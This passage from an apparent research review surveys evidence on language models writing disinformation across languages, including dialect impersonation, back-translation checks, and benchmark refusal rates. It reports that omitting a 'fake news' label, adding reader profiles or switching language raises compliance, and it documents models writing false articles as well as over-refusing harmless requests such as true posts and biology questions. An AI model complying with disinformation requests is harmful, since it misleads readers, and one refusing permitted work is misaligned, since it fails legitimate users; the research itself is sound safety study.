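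Three other language models judged the results by majority vote. The first three columns below run from 0 to 1. "Noise" means redundant or broken material, so a lower noise score is better. The last column shows, on a scale from 0 to 3, how well the texts suited their audience and platform.

| Language | In the requested language | Noise | Acceptable language | Tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 1.52 |
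| German | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Polish | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Slovak | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Ukrainian | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Estonian | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The table's averages understate the risk to Slovak and Estonian readers because they include some very weak models. The smallest Llama, with 1 billion parameters, scored 0.02 for acceptable language across the ten languages and wrote in the wrong one about half the time. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.93 and almost always used the right language. Even if its English was perfect, it must have averaged at least 0.92 in the other nine languages. Llama 3.3 and the largest Qwen3 scored nearly as well. A propagandist can pick the best model, so its score matters more than the average.

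A model's performance in English was a poor guide to its performance in other languages. Mistral Nemo tailored its English texts almost as well as Gemma 3 did (2.31 against 2.50), but in Estonian it scored 0.32 and Gemma 3 scored 1.91. Someone who tested both models only in English would miss this difference.

No native speakers checked the texts. This is a serious gap in a study of how well models write, because LLM judges can be inconsistent across languages. The large differences between models are more trustworthy than the exact scores.

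### The Walliserdeutsch experiment

Kucharavy, Seppey and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Resource Languages LLM Disinformation is Within Reach*, did use native speakers, and they chose a very hard case, Walliserdeutsch, a group of Swiss German dialects with about 100,000 speakers in the canton of Valais. Speakers of standard German and most other Swiss cannot understand it. It has no standard spelling and little public written record, so people write it as they pronounce it. Speakers can often tell which part of the canton another speaker comes from. This has protected the community, because outsiders who pose as locals are quickly found out.

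The researchers recruited four native speakers of the dialect and four French speakers from the staff of a college in the canton. The French speakers, who played the attackers, lived or worked among dialect speakers and could generally recognise the dialect but not read or write it. Kucharavy and colleagues regard them as a worst case, since a foreign propagandist would know far less about the region.

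Each native speaker first wrote three short news stories by hand, of the kind people share on social media. Both groups then received a short tutorial and tried to produce three stories each with the same model, Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. The French speakers could look for samples of the dialect online. One of the native speakers got nothing usable from the model.

A French-speaking expert in language models instead further trained a much smaller model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on 15 texts in the dialect, drawing on the stories the native speakers had written. The expert also gave the same requests to the original model, to separate the effect of the extra training from that of skilful instructions.

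The participants then rated a mixture of texts that excluded their own. They graded the quality of the dialect on the Swiss school scale of 1 to 6, and marked from −2 to +2 how sure they were that a machine or a person had written each text. They knew that anywhere from none to all of the texts might be genuine. One French speaker had seen the source of each text and could not take part, which left three French-speaking raters and four native speakers.

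| Source of the text | Native raters | French-speaking raters |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers using Llama 2 | Easily told it from handwritten dialect | Told it from handwritten dialect |
| French speakers using Llama 2 | Easily told it from handwritten dialect | Told it from handwritten dialect |
| Expert's adapted Llama 3 | Rated its dialect poor, but two of four took its author for human | No significant difference from handwritten dialect |

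In the first two rows, the native raters gave equally low marks to the texts that native speakers and French speakers had produced with Llama 2. Knowing the dialect did not help people get better text because the model could not write it, although the native speakers could see that the results were bad.

The extra training improved the model's texts but did not remove every flaw. A native speaker who reviewed the adapted model's texts found that the better ones slipped into standard German or other Swiss dialects in places. Real Walliserdeutsch writers do this too, which may be why the lapses did not reveal that a machine had written the texts. The worse texts contained word combinations that made no sense to a native speaker but looked right to an outsider.

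Kucharavy and colleagues conclude that the expert could not pass for a local among locals but could among their French-speaking neighbours. They worry that someone could show French speakers an invented Walliserdeutsch post with a French "translation" to set the two groups against each other. Because the readers would rely on the translation, they would only need to believe that the original was real.

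The finding about the native raters is weak because it rests on two of four people, and as a group the four still judged the adapted model's texts less human than the handwritten ones, by a statistically significant margin. The finding about the French speakers is weaker still. The test failed to detect a difference, but it used only three raters, who hardly agreed with one another about which texts were human (a consistency of 0.09, where 1 is perfect). Three people guessing almost at random would produce the same result. It seems safe to say that they could not reliably identify the dialect, but it is less certain that the model imitated it well.

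Another complication is that the native raters had supplied training texts for the model they were judging. The researchers found no copied passages, but a rater might have recognised a colleague's spelling habits and taken them for signs of a human author. The stories were also harmless, so the experiment tested impersonation, not whether anyone would believe a false claim.

However, the work ran from September 2023 to December 2024, and Llama 2 was already well behind the best commercial models when it began. Current models may write better Walliserdeutsch without any extra training, although nobody seems to have tested this with native speakers. The experiment does show that fifteen short texts, a few pages in all, can noticeably improve a small model's imitation of a dialect it could not write before. That much text is not hard to find, even for a language with almost no written record.

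### Checking a text one cannot read

A writer who doesn't know the language can't directly tell a good article from a bad one. Writers usually get around this with back-translation, in which a machine translates the text back into their own language and they compare the result with the original.

Zouhar, Novák and colleagues tested this on harmless messages in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (2021). They asked 52 English speakers to fill in web forms in Czech or Estonian using machine translation, for example to make a special request to a hotel. The participants could reword their English until they were satisfied, and sometimes saw a back-translation on screen. Native speakers graded 2,486 of the finished messages.

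Seeing a back-translation raised participants' confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale but did not significantly improve their messages. Most of the messages were already good (4.19 out of 5 on average), so there was little room for improvement. Overall, participants' confidence in a message correlated only weakly (0.14) with native speakers' ratings of its quality.

Back-translation can reveal some errors but miss others. In the experiment, one participant wrote "I teach my son English", and the Czech version contained the word for an Englishman instead of the language. Adding the word "language" fixed it. Back-translation is well suited to catching this kind of mistake because the meaning has changed. Another participant replaced "has expired" with "out of date" in a question about an identity card. The new Czech version was ungrammatical and used an old-fashioned expression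 meaning that the card had become obsolete. A translation system could easily turn that back into normal English, and the writer would see nothing wrong.

Back-translation, in which the writer checks a text by translating it back into their own language, tends to hide clumsy wording because translation systems are built to produce fluent text. The writer has a fair chance of spotting a wrong name or a missing "not". They will probably miss a stiff phrase, the wrong level of politeness or a word from the neighbouring country's dialect, and these are the things that make a native reader suspect a foreigner. The second translation can also add errors, leading the writer to "correct" a sentence that was fine.

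*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) compared back-translation with newer aids. Seventy-three English speakers who knew little or no Spanish each judged 20 translations of COVID-19 guidance. Half of the translations were safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour, and half contained errors serious enough to need a bilingual person's attention. Participants judged each translation first without help and then again with one of four aids.

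| Aid | Correct decisions with the aid | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected errors highlighted in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| Another model's explanation of the translation's quality | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Questions answered from both the original and the back-translation | 76.5% | 7.8% |

Guessing would have given 50%. Back-translation clearly helped here, unlike in the Czech and Estonian study, perhaps because participants only had to spot errors the researchers had planted, not repair them. But they still made the wrong decision more than a quarter of the time. They were also generally better at recognising good translations than bad ones, although spotting the bad ones matters more to someone who wants to avoid embarrassment.

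Ki and colleagues found that participants abandoned correct decisions more often after reading misleading explanations from the second model than with any other aid, even though they rated its explanations highly for helpfulness and trust. These aids used models from 2024 or earlier, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes in Spanish.

A second model may be of little help in checking a draft in a smaller language. Chen and Jumelet also asked models which of two sentences was grammatical, which is roughly what a writer does when using one model to check another. For the largest Gemma 3, their figures imply an accuracy of about 91% in the seven languages with the most text but only about 57% in the 36 with the least, where guessing would give 50%. Some models did poorly in almost every language. Llama 3 averaged 57% across all of them, even though it assigned the correct sentence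 a higher probability 79% of the time. Automatic checks are therefore least reliable in the languages where drafts most need them. They work best in languages such as Spanish and Russian, where the draft was probably good already.

Very few experiments have tested people writing in languages they don't speak. The Walliserdeutsch study seems to be the only one about disinformation. The other two used harmless text, and one of them used translation systems that predate chatbots. Nobody appears to have asked people who know no Polish, for example, to produce false Polish articles with a current model and then shown the articles to Polish readers. The measurements of grammar make it likely that many such articles would pass as genuine, but that is an inference from how models write.

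A propagandist may not need to know whether an article is convincing before publishing it. Secondary Infektion kept posting for six years despite its poor grammar, and operators who already use models to translate lose little by publishing a flawed article. Those who care about quality can pay a native speaker to read the drafts, which takes far less time than writing them. But this lets another person in on the operation, a risk that using a model alone would avoid.

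## How often do models refuse, and how far does the form of the request matter?

How often a model refuses to write false news depends partly on the model, but often more on the wording of the request. The most direct evidence comes from *JailNewsBench*, a test set that Kaneko and colleagues built from real news and tried on nine models released in 2024 and 2025.

### The same request with and without a label

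Kaneko and colleagues collected about 10,000 true news stories from each of 34 countries and territories, published between August 2020 and November 2021, and discarded the shortest. For each remaining story, GPT-5 chose the most likely motive for falsifying it from four options: money, political influence, the standing of a social group, and the audience's state of mind. It then wrote an instruction based on that motive.

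Each instruction quotes a true story and asks for an article that contradicts it with invented details. One begins with a report about Leinster, an Irish rugby team defending its title, and asks for an article in which the team is falling apart. The dataset has about 300,000 instructions in 22 languages, and native speakers checked the 10% reserved for testing.

For safety, Kaneko and colleagues left out recent news, politically unstable regions and regions with laws against fake news. Most of the remaining regions are wealthy and stable, and the dataset has no Russian, Hindi or Arabic and no African language. They also warn that the age of the news may make the models look better than they are, because a model trained on the true story can more easily recognise the false version.

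Each model received the instructions both as GPT-5 had written them and with an added opening that openly called the task fake news. The table gives averages over all regions, although the models' defences were somewhat stronger for American and other English-language news.

| Model | Compliance, labelled as fake news | Compliance, no label | Malformed, no label | Harmfulness (0–4), no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
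| GPT-5 | 10.2% | 51.2% | 4.4% | 2.9 |
| Claude 4 | 11.8% | 47.3% | 4.8% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 12.5% | 49.8% | 6.1% | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 13.7% | 64.1% | 7.0% | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 15.2% | 67.5% | 8.3% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.9% | 62.9% | 6.5% | 2.3 |
| Llama3-70B | 18.6% | 60.6% | 6.7% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.4% | 69.2% | 8.8% | 2.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 20.3% | 65.8% | 7.6% | 2.1 |

Leaving out the label raised compliance by 36 to 52 percentage points, depending on the model. The gap between the most and least compliant models was much smaller, at 10 points with the label and 22 without it. The six open-weight models, in the lower rows, complied more often than the three commercial ones in both conditions. Malformed outputs were rare and hardly changed, so they can't explain the effect of the label.

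The label added very little information, since the unlabelled instruction still contained the true story and a request for invented details that contradicted it. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini evidently detected this some of the time, as they declined roughly half of the unlabelled requests. But in many other cases, they refused only when the user called the article fake. Propagandists, unlike researchers, have no reason to use that word in a request, so the unlabelled figures are the better guide to misuse.

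Kaneko and colleagues defined compliance broadly, counting every reply that was not a refusal. This includes articles with a disclaimer and articles that kept to the true story without saying so. Articles that kept to the true story were probably uncommon from the commercial models, whose articles scored relatively high for following the harmful instruction.

Reworking requests to get around refusals raised average compliance further, to between 75% and 86%. The top of that range is uncertain because a more detailed breakdown in the paper gives figures about ten points higher for Qwen3-30B and Llama3-70B. The motive mattered much less than the wording. No model's compliance rate varied by more than 7.5 points between motives, though political instructions had the highest rate in eight of the nine models.

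### How harmful the articles were

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 also scored the finished articles from 0 to 4 on eight scales. Four scales measure how far the text contradicts the true story, how hard its claims are to check, how closely it follows the harmful instruction, and how much it resembles professional reporting. The other four measure how many people it could harm, how large its topic is, how biased it is, and how strongly it urges readers to act. The harmfulness score is the average of all eight. The paper gives its highest score as 3.5 out of 5, although the scales stop at 4.

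Averaging such different measures gives odd results. An article about a pandemic scores higher for its topic than one about a town council, even if it is badly written. A calm, balanced-sounding falsehood scores lower than a rant for bias and agitation, although it might fool more people. Still, the average score matched native speakers' rankings of the articles moderately well (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is perfect), compared with 0.52 for a single overall rating by the same judges.

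The commercial models refused more often than the open-weight ones, but the articles they did write scored as more harmful. Multiplying a model's compliance rate by its harmfulness score gives a crude measure of harm per request. For unlabelled requests, this is 1.48 for GPT-5 and 1.38 for Llama3-8B, a much weaker model that complied far more often. The small difference is not meaningful, because the calculation treats the scores as true quantities, which they are not. But the similar results suggest that GPT-5's more frequent refusals roughly cancelled out its greater skill.

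Eight of the nine models wrote more harmful articles when the request was openly labelled than when it was not. GPT-5's average rose from 2.9 to 3.3. Perhaps a model that accepts a labelled request writes a more blatant falsehood, or perhaps the few requests that were accepted differed from the rest.

All these rates describe a single attempt. If a model complies with probability *p* each time, the chance of getting at least one article in *n* attempts is

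1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At GPT-5's labelled rate of 10.2%, ten attempts would succeed 66% of the time. At its unlabelled rate of 51.2%, three attempts would succeed 88% of the time. These figures assume that every request has the same chance of success. If a model always refuses nine stories out of ten and always writes the tenth, its average rate is still 10%, but asking again for a refused story never works. Real models probably fall between these extremes.

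### Articles written for a particular reader

An influence operation may want different versions of a story for different audiences. *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (Zugecova, Macko and colleagues, 2024) found that models refused less often when asked to make a false story appeal to a particular group, such as pensioners or conservatives. One might expect more refusals, because such a request is one more sign that the user wants to manipulate someone.

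Researchers gave six models six false narratives about health and politics, in English, with seven target groups such as students, parents and European liberals. Some requests mentioned no group, some named one, and some also described it in detail. The resulting collection, PerDisNews, has 2,268 texts, with three articles per request. The paper's figures imply that the models refused about 15.6% of the requests with no target group, 13.5% of those that named one and 10.5% of those that also described it.

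Those averages mostly reflect Google's Gemma 2, which refused about two-thirds of its requests and accounted for about four-fifths of all refusals. Falcon refused 7%, Llama 3.1 refused 5%, and GPT-4o, Mistral and Vicuna each refused 1% or less. The paper reports that the pattern still held for each model separately. Apart from the refusals, only 20 texts contradicted the narrative they were meant to support.

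Leite and colleagues applied the idea on a far larger scale. They had eight models write articles about 324 false narratives in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi, for 150 reader profiles, each combining a country, a generation and a political leaning. The collection, AI-TRAITS, holds about 1.6 million texts. The table shows compliance as the share of well-formed replies that were articles without a disclaimer.

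| Model | No reader profile | With a reader profile |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.6% | 93.8% |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 89.6% | 93.7% |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.5% | 63.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| All models | 78.2% | 82.2% |

The profile raised compliance by four points overall. Gemma, Mistral and Qwen account for most of the increase, while Claude and Grok barely changed. Compliance fell slightly for Llama, and the paper doesn't explain why. The effect also varied by language, with compliance rising by almost eight points in English but hardly at all in Hindi.

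The choice of model mattered much more than the profile. Grok wrote nearly everything requested, and Claude wrote about half. Including malformed outputs in the total lowers the rates with a profile to 93.2% for Grok and 48.0% for Claude, but leaves the gap unchanged. Grok refused 0.1% of the requests.

These rates are not directly comparable with those of Kaneko and colleagues, because Leite and colleagues mixed requests that called the article fake with requests that did not, and took their narratives from fact-checkers instead of altered news reports. The profile's effect still looks small beside the label's, which was about ten times as large.

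It's also unclear whether the profile itself lowered the refusal rate. A request with a profile is longer and contains more ordinary writing advice, and Zugecova and colleagues acknowledge that length alone might explain the difference. A fair test would add the same amount of irrelevant text to some requests. The result for the user is the same either way, but developers need to know the cause to fix the problem.

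According to automatic classifiers, articles that reflected their target reader used 4.28 persuasion techniques on average, compared with 3.01 in articles written for no particular reader. This may not make them more persuasive. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4's political messages persuaded people, but messages tailored to the individual reader were no more persuasive than generic ones.

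Leite and colleagues also found that refusals varied by topic. Models refused most often when the narratives were about religion, health or crime, and least often when they were about justice or the economy. The researchers report a refusal rate of 54.8% for narratives mentioning Volodymyr Zelensky, Adolf Hitler or Nazism. The rate is identical for all three, which suggests that they appeared in the same narrative, so it is weak evidence that any one of them triggers refusals.

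### One model, very different rates

A more recent test, *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), also found large differences between models. It monitors about a million items a week from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. A language model picks out claims that would do harm if widely believed, and each week the test gives 50 of these to the models and asks for a social media post. The scores leave out claims that a fact-checking model labelled true, but some of the rest are misleading or unverifiable rather than plainly false.

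In July 2026, compliance across 17 models ranged from 9.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 90.7% for Mistral's small model Ministral 14B. All the requests were in English, and none mentioned disinformation or revealed where the claim came from. They ranged from a plain request, which had the highest compliance rate, to more manipulative versions. As the results of Kaneko and colleagues also suggest, a request that doesn't state its purpose may need no further disguise.

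A model's refusal rate means little without the test that produced it, because the same model can look strict in one test and permissive in another. Claude Opus 5 wrote no post in 44% of the cases in *InfoOps Bench*. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) asked models to write posts supporting false claims in a simulated social network. In that test, Opus 5 refused 3 of 540 requests (0.6%), Claude Sonnet 5 refused 2.4%, and the other eight models never refused. The tests differed in both their claims and their wording, so the gap between Opus 5's results can't be attributed to either one alone.

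*DeflectBench* (2026) gives more direct evidence that wording matters. It asks four models for deliberately fallacious arguments about various claims. Two of the models almost never refused. The other two, Claude and GPT, tended to refuse the same requests (a correlation of 0.68), and the paper attributes this to how the requests were framed, not to their content. Claude also refused more often when the claim was a matter of fact (54.3%) than when it was contested (38.7%).

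Models generally refuse requests for falsehoods less often than requests for other kinds of harmful content. When Kaneko and colleagues changed their instructions to ask for abusive or prejudiced content, compliance dropped by about two to five points. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found a far wider gap in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused 92% of requests about violent crime but only 17% of those involving defamation, meaning false claims that damage someone's reputation. That study gave each model only about 200 requests across all categories, so the figure for any one category is rough.

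### What refusing more would cost

Developers could train models to refuse far more of these requests, but many honest requests look the same. A council employee may ask for a news release saying that a polling station has moved. A novelist may need a newspaper report about a coup, and a researcher may need false articles to train a detector. The model usually can't tell whether the polling station has moved, especially if it moved after the model's training ended. To refuse reliably, the model would have to judge either whether the claim is true or what the user intends, and it often has little information about either.

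Early models did not reliably refuse requests for disinformation while answering harmless questions. In the election study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral each refused one harmless question but none of the requests for disinformation material. Gemini 1.0 Pro, Llama 2 and Gemma often refused disinformation requests, but of the three, only Gemini answered all the harmless questions. Williams and colleagues also warn that the public would lose trust in models that kept refusing to write from one side of politics.

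Quelle and colleagues asked current models to write posts making true claims, in two sets of 50. The first set contained uncontroversial claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. The second contained well-documented claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. The table shows how often some of the models wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

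| Model | State-linked claims | Uncontroversial true claims | True claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 34% | 96% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 98% |

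The two Claude models were the hardest to use for propaganda, but they also failed to write a straightforward post about an uncontroversial fact 30% of the time. GPT-5.4 Mini blocked about two-thirds of the propaganda and almost none of the harmless posts, which shows that a model can block most propaganda without failing on as many harmless requests as Claude does. However, no model in the test was both as resistant to propaganda as Claude and as helpful with harmless posts as GPT.

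How much this matters depends on how many of these requests come from propagandists. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 does. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.4 Mini would fail about 60 honest users for every propagandist's request it blocked, and Claude Haiku 4.5 would fail about 330. Someone who thinks a single propaganda post does great damage might accept either ratio. But a propagandist whose request Claude refuses can use Ministral instead, so Claude's refusals prevent less propaganda than they otherwise would.

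The last column shows that a refusal may have nothing to do with whether a claim is false. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K3, both Chinese models, wrote far fewer posts when a true claim embarrassed China. Part of Kimi's drop came from a filter run by its provider, Moonshot, which blocked 55 of the 200 requests. Both GPT models in the table also wrote noticeably fewer posts, while Claude Opus 5 wrote more. A low compliance rate for propaganda can therefore partly reflect political censorship, and Quelle and colleagues conclude that it does for the Chinese models.

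Outside disinformation research, estimates of how often models refuse harmless requests vary widely. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several recent models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest, an older set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set, they refused 15.2% to 45.2%. A separate filter that screens requests before they reach Claude Opus 5 blocked 517 of the study's 5,914 harmless requests, or about 9%.

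Models seem to refuse political writing requests less often when the user has an ordinary purpose. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), models drafted or improved social media posts on contested topics. GPT-5.6 Luna refused fewer than 1% of the requests, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b refused between 1% and 9%, depending on the task. However, these posts expressed opinions rather than claims that a model might flag as possibly false.

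Some models often refuse harmless biology requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) put 12 harmless research requests to each model five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Twelve requests are a small sample, and a developer may accept more unnecessary refusals where the feared harm is a biological weapon. A similarly high refusal rate on news requests would make a model nearly useless to a journalist.

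A model can also write something other than what the user asked for. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a post every time in the propaganda test, but more than half of the posts softened the claim or left it out. Such a post doesn't serve a propagandist's purpose but still gives an honest user something to work with. Changing the request can also spoil legitimate work. Claude Haiku scored low on uncontroversial facts partly because it added unrequested advice about journalistic ethics, which the judge counted as weakening the claim. Advice like that is easy to delete, but a speechwriter who asks for a forceful statement of a disputed position may not notice that the model has toned it down.

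## Do models refuse less often in languages other than English?

In April 2023, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ChatGPT for articles supporting seven false stories about China. It made each request in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. *ChatGPT-3.5 Generates More Disinformation in Chinese than in English* (Wang, 2023) reports that the chatbot declined to write six of the seven articles in English, even after repeated attempts, but wrote all seven in both Chinese scripts.

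Asked to write that the United States had staged the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, ChatGPT declined in English and described the protests as a genuine grassroots movement, but in traditional Chinese it wrote that the United States had directed them. It also wrote articles in simplified and traditional Chinese blaming American soldiers for bringing COVID-19 to Wuhan. The simplified Chinese article included an American denial, but the traditional one attributed quotes to a Chinese government spokesperson and the American military that NewsGuard could find no record of.

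Seven stories is a very small sample, although all six that came out differently went the same way, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. The choice of topic is a bigger problem. Some of the stories match the Chinese government's position, so a model's training data may contain far more support for them in Chinese than in English. The test cannot show whether ChatGPT was less careful in Chinese generally or only about stories that Chinese sources often repeat.

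### The same claims in eight languages

The most thorough test since then is GlobalLies, the dataset that Khan and colleagues built for *To Lie or Not to Lie?* They collected false claims that spread in 2025 in the United States, Turkey, Pakistan, Nigeria, Nepal, Iran, Cameroon and the Arab countries. A researcher from each region searched local fact-checkers' work for claims that could do harm, and the team turned them into 440 plain requests for an article, 50 to 60 per region. They translated every request by hand into English, Arabic, French, Igbo, Nepali, Turkish, Farsi and Urdu. Each language therefore gets the same mixture of local and foreign claims, whereas NewsGuard had used only stories about China.

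GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B each answered all 3,520 requests, and a native speaker of each language labelled the replies as complied or refused. The researchers also had people label replies from Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese open-weight model, but without Igbo or the Nigerian claims. The paper breaks down compliance by region, and averaging over the regions gives these rates:

| Language of the request | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
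|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 80% | 76% |
| French | 94% | 79% | 94% |
| Arabic | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Turkish | 84% | 87% | 93% |
| Farsi | 89% | 89% | 87% |
| Urdu | 97% | 92% | 93% |
| Nepali | 91% | 99% | 96% |
| Igbo | 64% | 94% | – |

All three models complied more often in most of the other languages than in English, and some of the gaps are large. Llama refused about one request in five in English and almost none in Nepali. Khan and colleagues write that English consistently has the lowest compliance rates. That is true of Qwen, but GPT-4o complied less often in Igbo and slightly less often in Turkish than in English, and Llama was about as cautious in French as in English.

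The amount of text available in a language does not explain its compliance rate very well. GPT-4o complied more often in French than in Nepali, though French has far more text online. The researchers found no statistically significant correlation between a language's compliance rate and its share of mC4, a public multilingual text collection. With only eight languages, though, they would have missed anything but a very strong correlation.

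### The Igbo exception

As Khan and colleagues suggest, GPT-4o may have refused more often in Igbo because its Igbo was poor. Llama complied with 94% of the Igbo requests, so the language itself does not make models refuse.

Other tests have found that models do refuse harmless requests in languages they handle poorly. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, found that a small Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless requests in Punjabi. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions, GPT-4o declined 1.5% of the questions in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu but none in English. This fits the explanation, but an increase of at most two points is much smaller than the 22-point gap between English and Igbo.

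GPT-4o complied with 98% of the Igbo requests about Iran, but with between 45% and 68% of those about seven other regions. This counts against poor Igbo as the explanation, because it should have affected the claims about Iran as well. Perhaps those claims were easier to write about, or perhaps the labelling was inconsistent. The paper doesn't discuss the figure.

Asking GPT-4o for Igbo articles about true claims would be a good way to settle the matter. If it refused those nearly as often as articles about false ones, its refusals would have little to do with falsehood. Khan and colleagues collected 400 true claims for another experiment, in which Llama wrote almost all of the articles, but they report no such result for GPT-4o.

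The exception also doesn't apply to every model. *LSR* (2026), a safety test for West African languages, found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only about 50% in Igbo. The test covered harms other than disinformation and used only 14 requests per language, so a single reply changes the rate by seven points. But the small sample is unlikely to explain a 40-point gap on its own.

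### The language of the request and the country it concerns

GlobalLies makes it possible to separate the effect of a request's language from the effect of the country it concerns. Given the same claims from Cameroon, GPT-4o wrote 77% of the articles when asked in English, 93% in French and 100% in Urdu, so the country cannot explain the difference. Switching from English did not always raise the rate, which was also 77% in Turkish and only 55% in Igbo.

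Comparing countries is harder because the claims collected in Nigeria differ from those collected in Iran. Khan and colleagues say both models were more cautious about the United States, but averaged over the eight languages, GPT-4o complied less often with claims from four of the other seven regions than with American ones. A region could also have a low compliance rate simply because its fact-checkers covered more outrageous stories.

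The researchers solved this with templates. They replaced the country, city or person in each claim with a blank, then filled the blanks from a list of 6,867 places, people, news agencies and groups across 195 countries. For example, a claim that a vaccine developed in Nigeria causes infertility became the same claim about a vaccine developed in each of the other countries. They sent all 669,280 requests to Llama and used a second copy of Llama to label the replies.

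In English, Llama wrote 65.6% of the requested articles about the United States and 65.9% of those about the United Kingdom, but 82.0% of those about Yemen and 83.3% of those about Eswatini. The researchers compared each country's rate with its Human Development Index, a United Nations score from 0 to 1 that combines income, education and life expectancy. They used the index as a rough measure of how well the training data represents a country. The correlation was −0.355, so compliance tended to be higher for less developed countries.

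The correlation is statistically significant but weak, with the index accounting for about 12.6% of the variation between countries. The fitted line falls by 8.29 percentage points for each point on the index, which predicts a gap of less than five percentage points between a country at 0.4 and one at 0.95. The actual gap between the United States and Eswatini was almost 18 percentage points. The correlation was slightly stronger in French (−0.42), weaker in Turkish, Arabic and Igbo, and indistinguishable from zero in Nepali, Urdu and Farsi.

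Neglect of poorer countries in the training data is one possible explanation. Another is that some false claims are more plausible in some places than in others. One template is a story about two cases of the Marburg virus, which has caused outbreaks in several African countries. A model that judges claims partly by their plausibility would write that story more readily about Uganda than about New Zealand, even if it were equally careful about both. The researchers checked whether the substitutions had accidentally produced true claims, and found only 2 in a sample of 50 that could be read as true, but they did not check how plausible the false ones were.

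The differences between regions also depend on the language. In English, Llama's average rates for 12 parts of the world ranged from 67% for North America to 81% for North Africa. The range was only 79% to 83% in Nepali and 85% to 90% in Turkish. Llama's extra caution about rich Western countries therefore appears mainly in English and French.

Much of that caution concerns named people. The table shows Llama's compliance for three kinds of template, averaged over all countries.

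| Claim about | English | French | Arabic | Nepali | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country | 77% | 70% | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| A political figure | 58% | 49% | 72% | 78% | 84% |
| Another public figure | 41% | 37% | 69% | 76% | 83% |

The difference in refusal rates between English and Nepali is 4 points for claims about countries and 35 points for claims about public figures who are not politicians. The same model would therefore show a large language gap on a test made up of celebrity rumours and almost none on a test made up of rumours about governments.

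### Local stories in the local language

Perhaps the most practical comparison in GlobalLies is between each region's own claims in English and the same claims in the local language. An operation aimed at Turkish readers would probably want stories about Turkey in Turkish, and would have little use for stories about Cameroon in Urdu.

| Claims and local language | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, local | Llama, English | Llama, local |
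|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab countries, Arabic | 80% | 92% | 88% | 91% |
| Cameroon, French | 77% | 93% | 80% | 89% |
| Iran, Farsi | 88% | 98% | 80% | 75% |
| Nepal, Nepali | 87% | 89% | 89% | 98% |
| Nigeria, Igbo | 77% | 58% | 69% | 88% |
| Pakistan, Urdu | 96% | 98% | 82% | 100% |
| Turkey, Turkish | 97% | 87% | 82% | 93% |

On average, asking in the local language raised compliance by 2 percentage points for GPT-4o and 9 for Llama. Each figure is based on only 50 to 60 requests, so differences of a few points aren't meaningful, and even a 10-point gap could be due to chance. Switching from English seems to have given Turkish or Nigerian propagandists no advantage, particularly with GPT-4o.

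### When a model labels the replies

The large template experiment also gives compliance rates by language, and they look quite different from those based on human labels. Averaged over the 12 parts of the world, English was in the middle for Llama, with 75% compliance. Farsi was lowest at 58% and Turkish highest at 88%. Google's Gemma 3 complied most often in English (89%) and least often in Urdu (37%).

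The conflict is clearest for Qwen. By human labels, it complied with 76% of requests in English and 96% in Nepali. In the template experiment, with Llama as the judge, the gap reversed, and Qwen complied with 86% in English and 70% in Nepali.

Unlike the earlier experiment, the later one used templates that put random names into the claims, and a model instead of people to judge the replies. The judge agreed with people on about 90% of replies overall, though noticeably less often in Igbo, so its mistakes could explain part of the reversal but probably not all of it. Something also seems to have gone wrong in Farsi, where Llama's compliance rate ranged from zero for at least one country to 89% for the highest.

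The human labels are more trustworthy here because native speakers read the replies, and the requests used claims that people had really spread. They cover far fewer requests, but 440 per language is enough to detect a ten-point gap. The template experiment is better evidence about countries than about languages, because comparing countries within one language keeps the judge's language constant.

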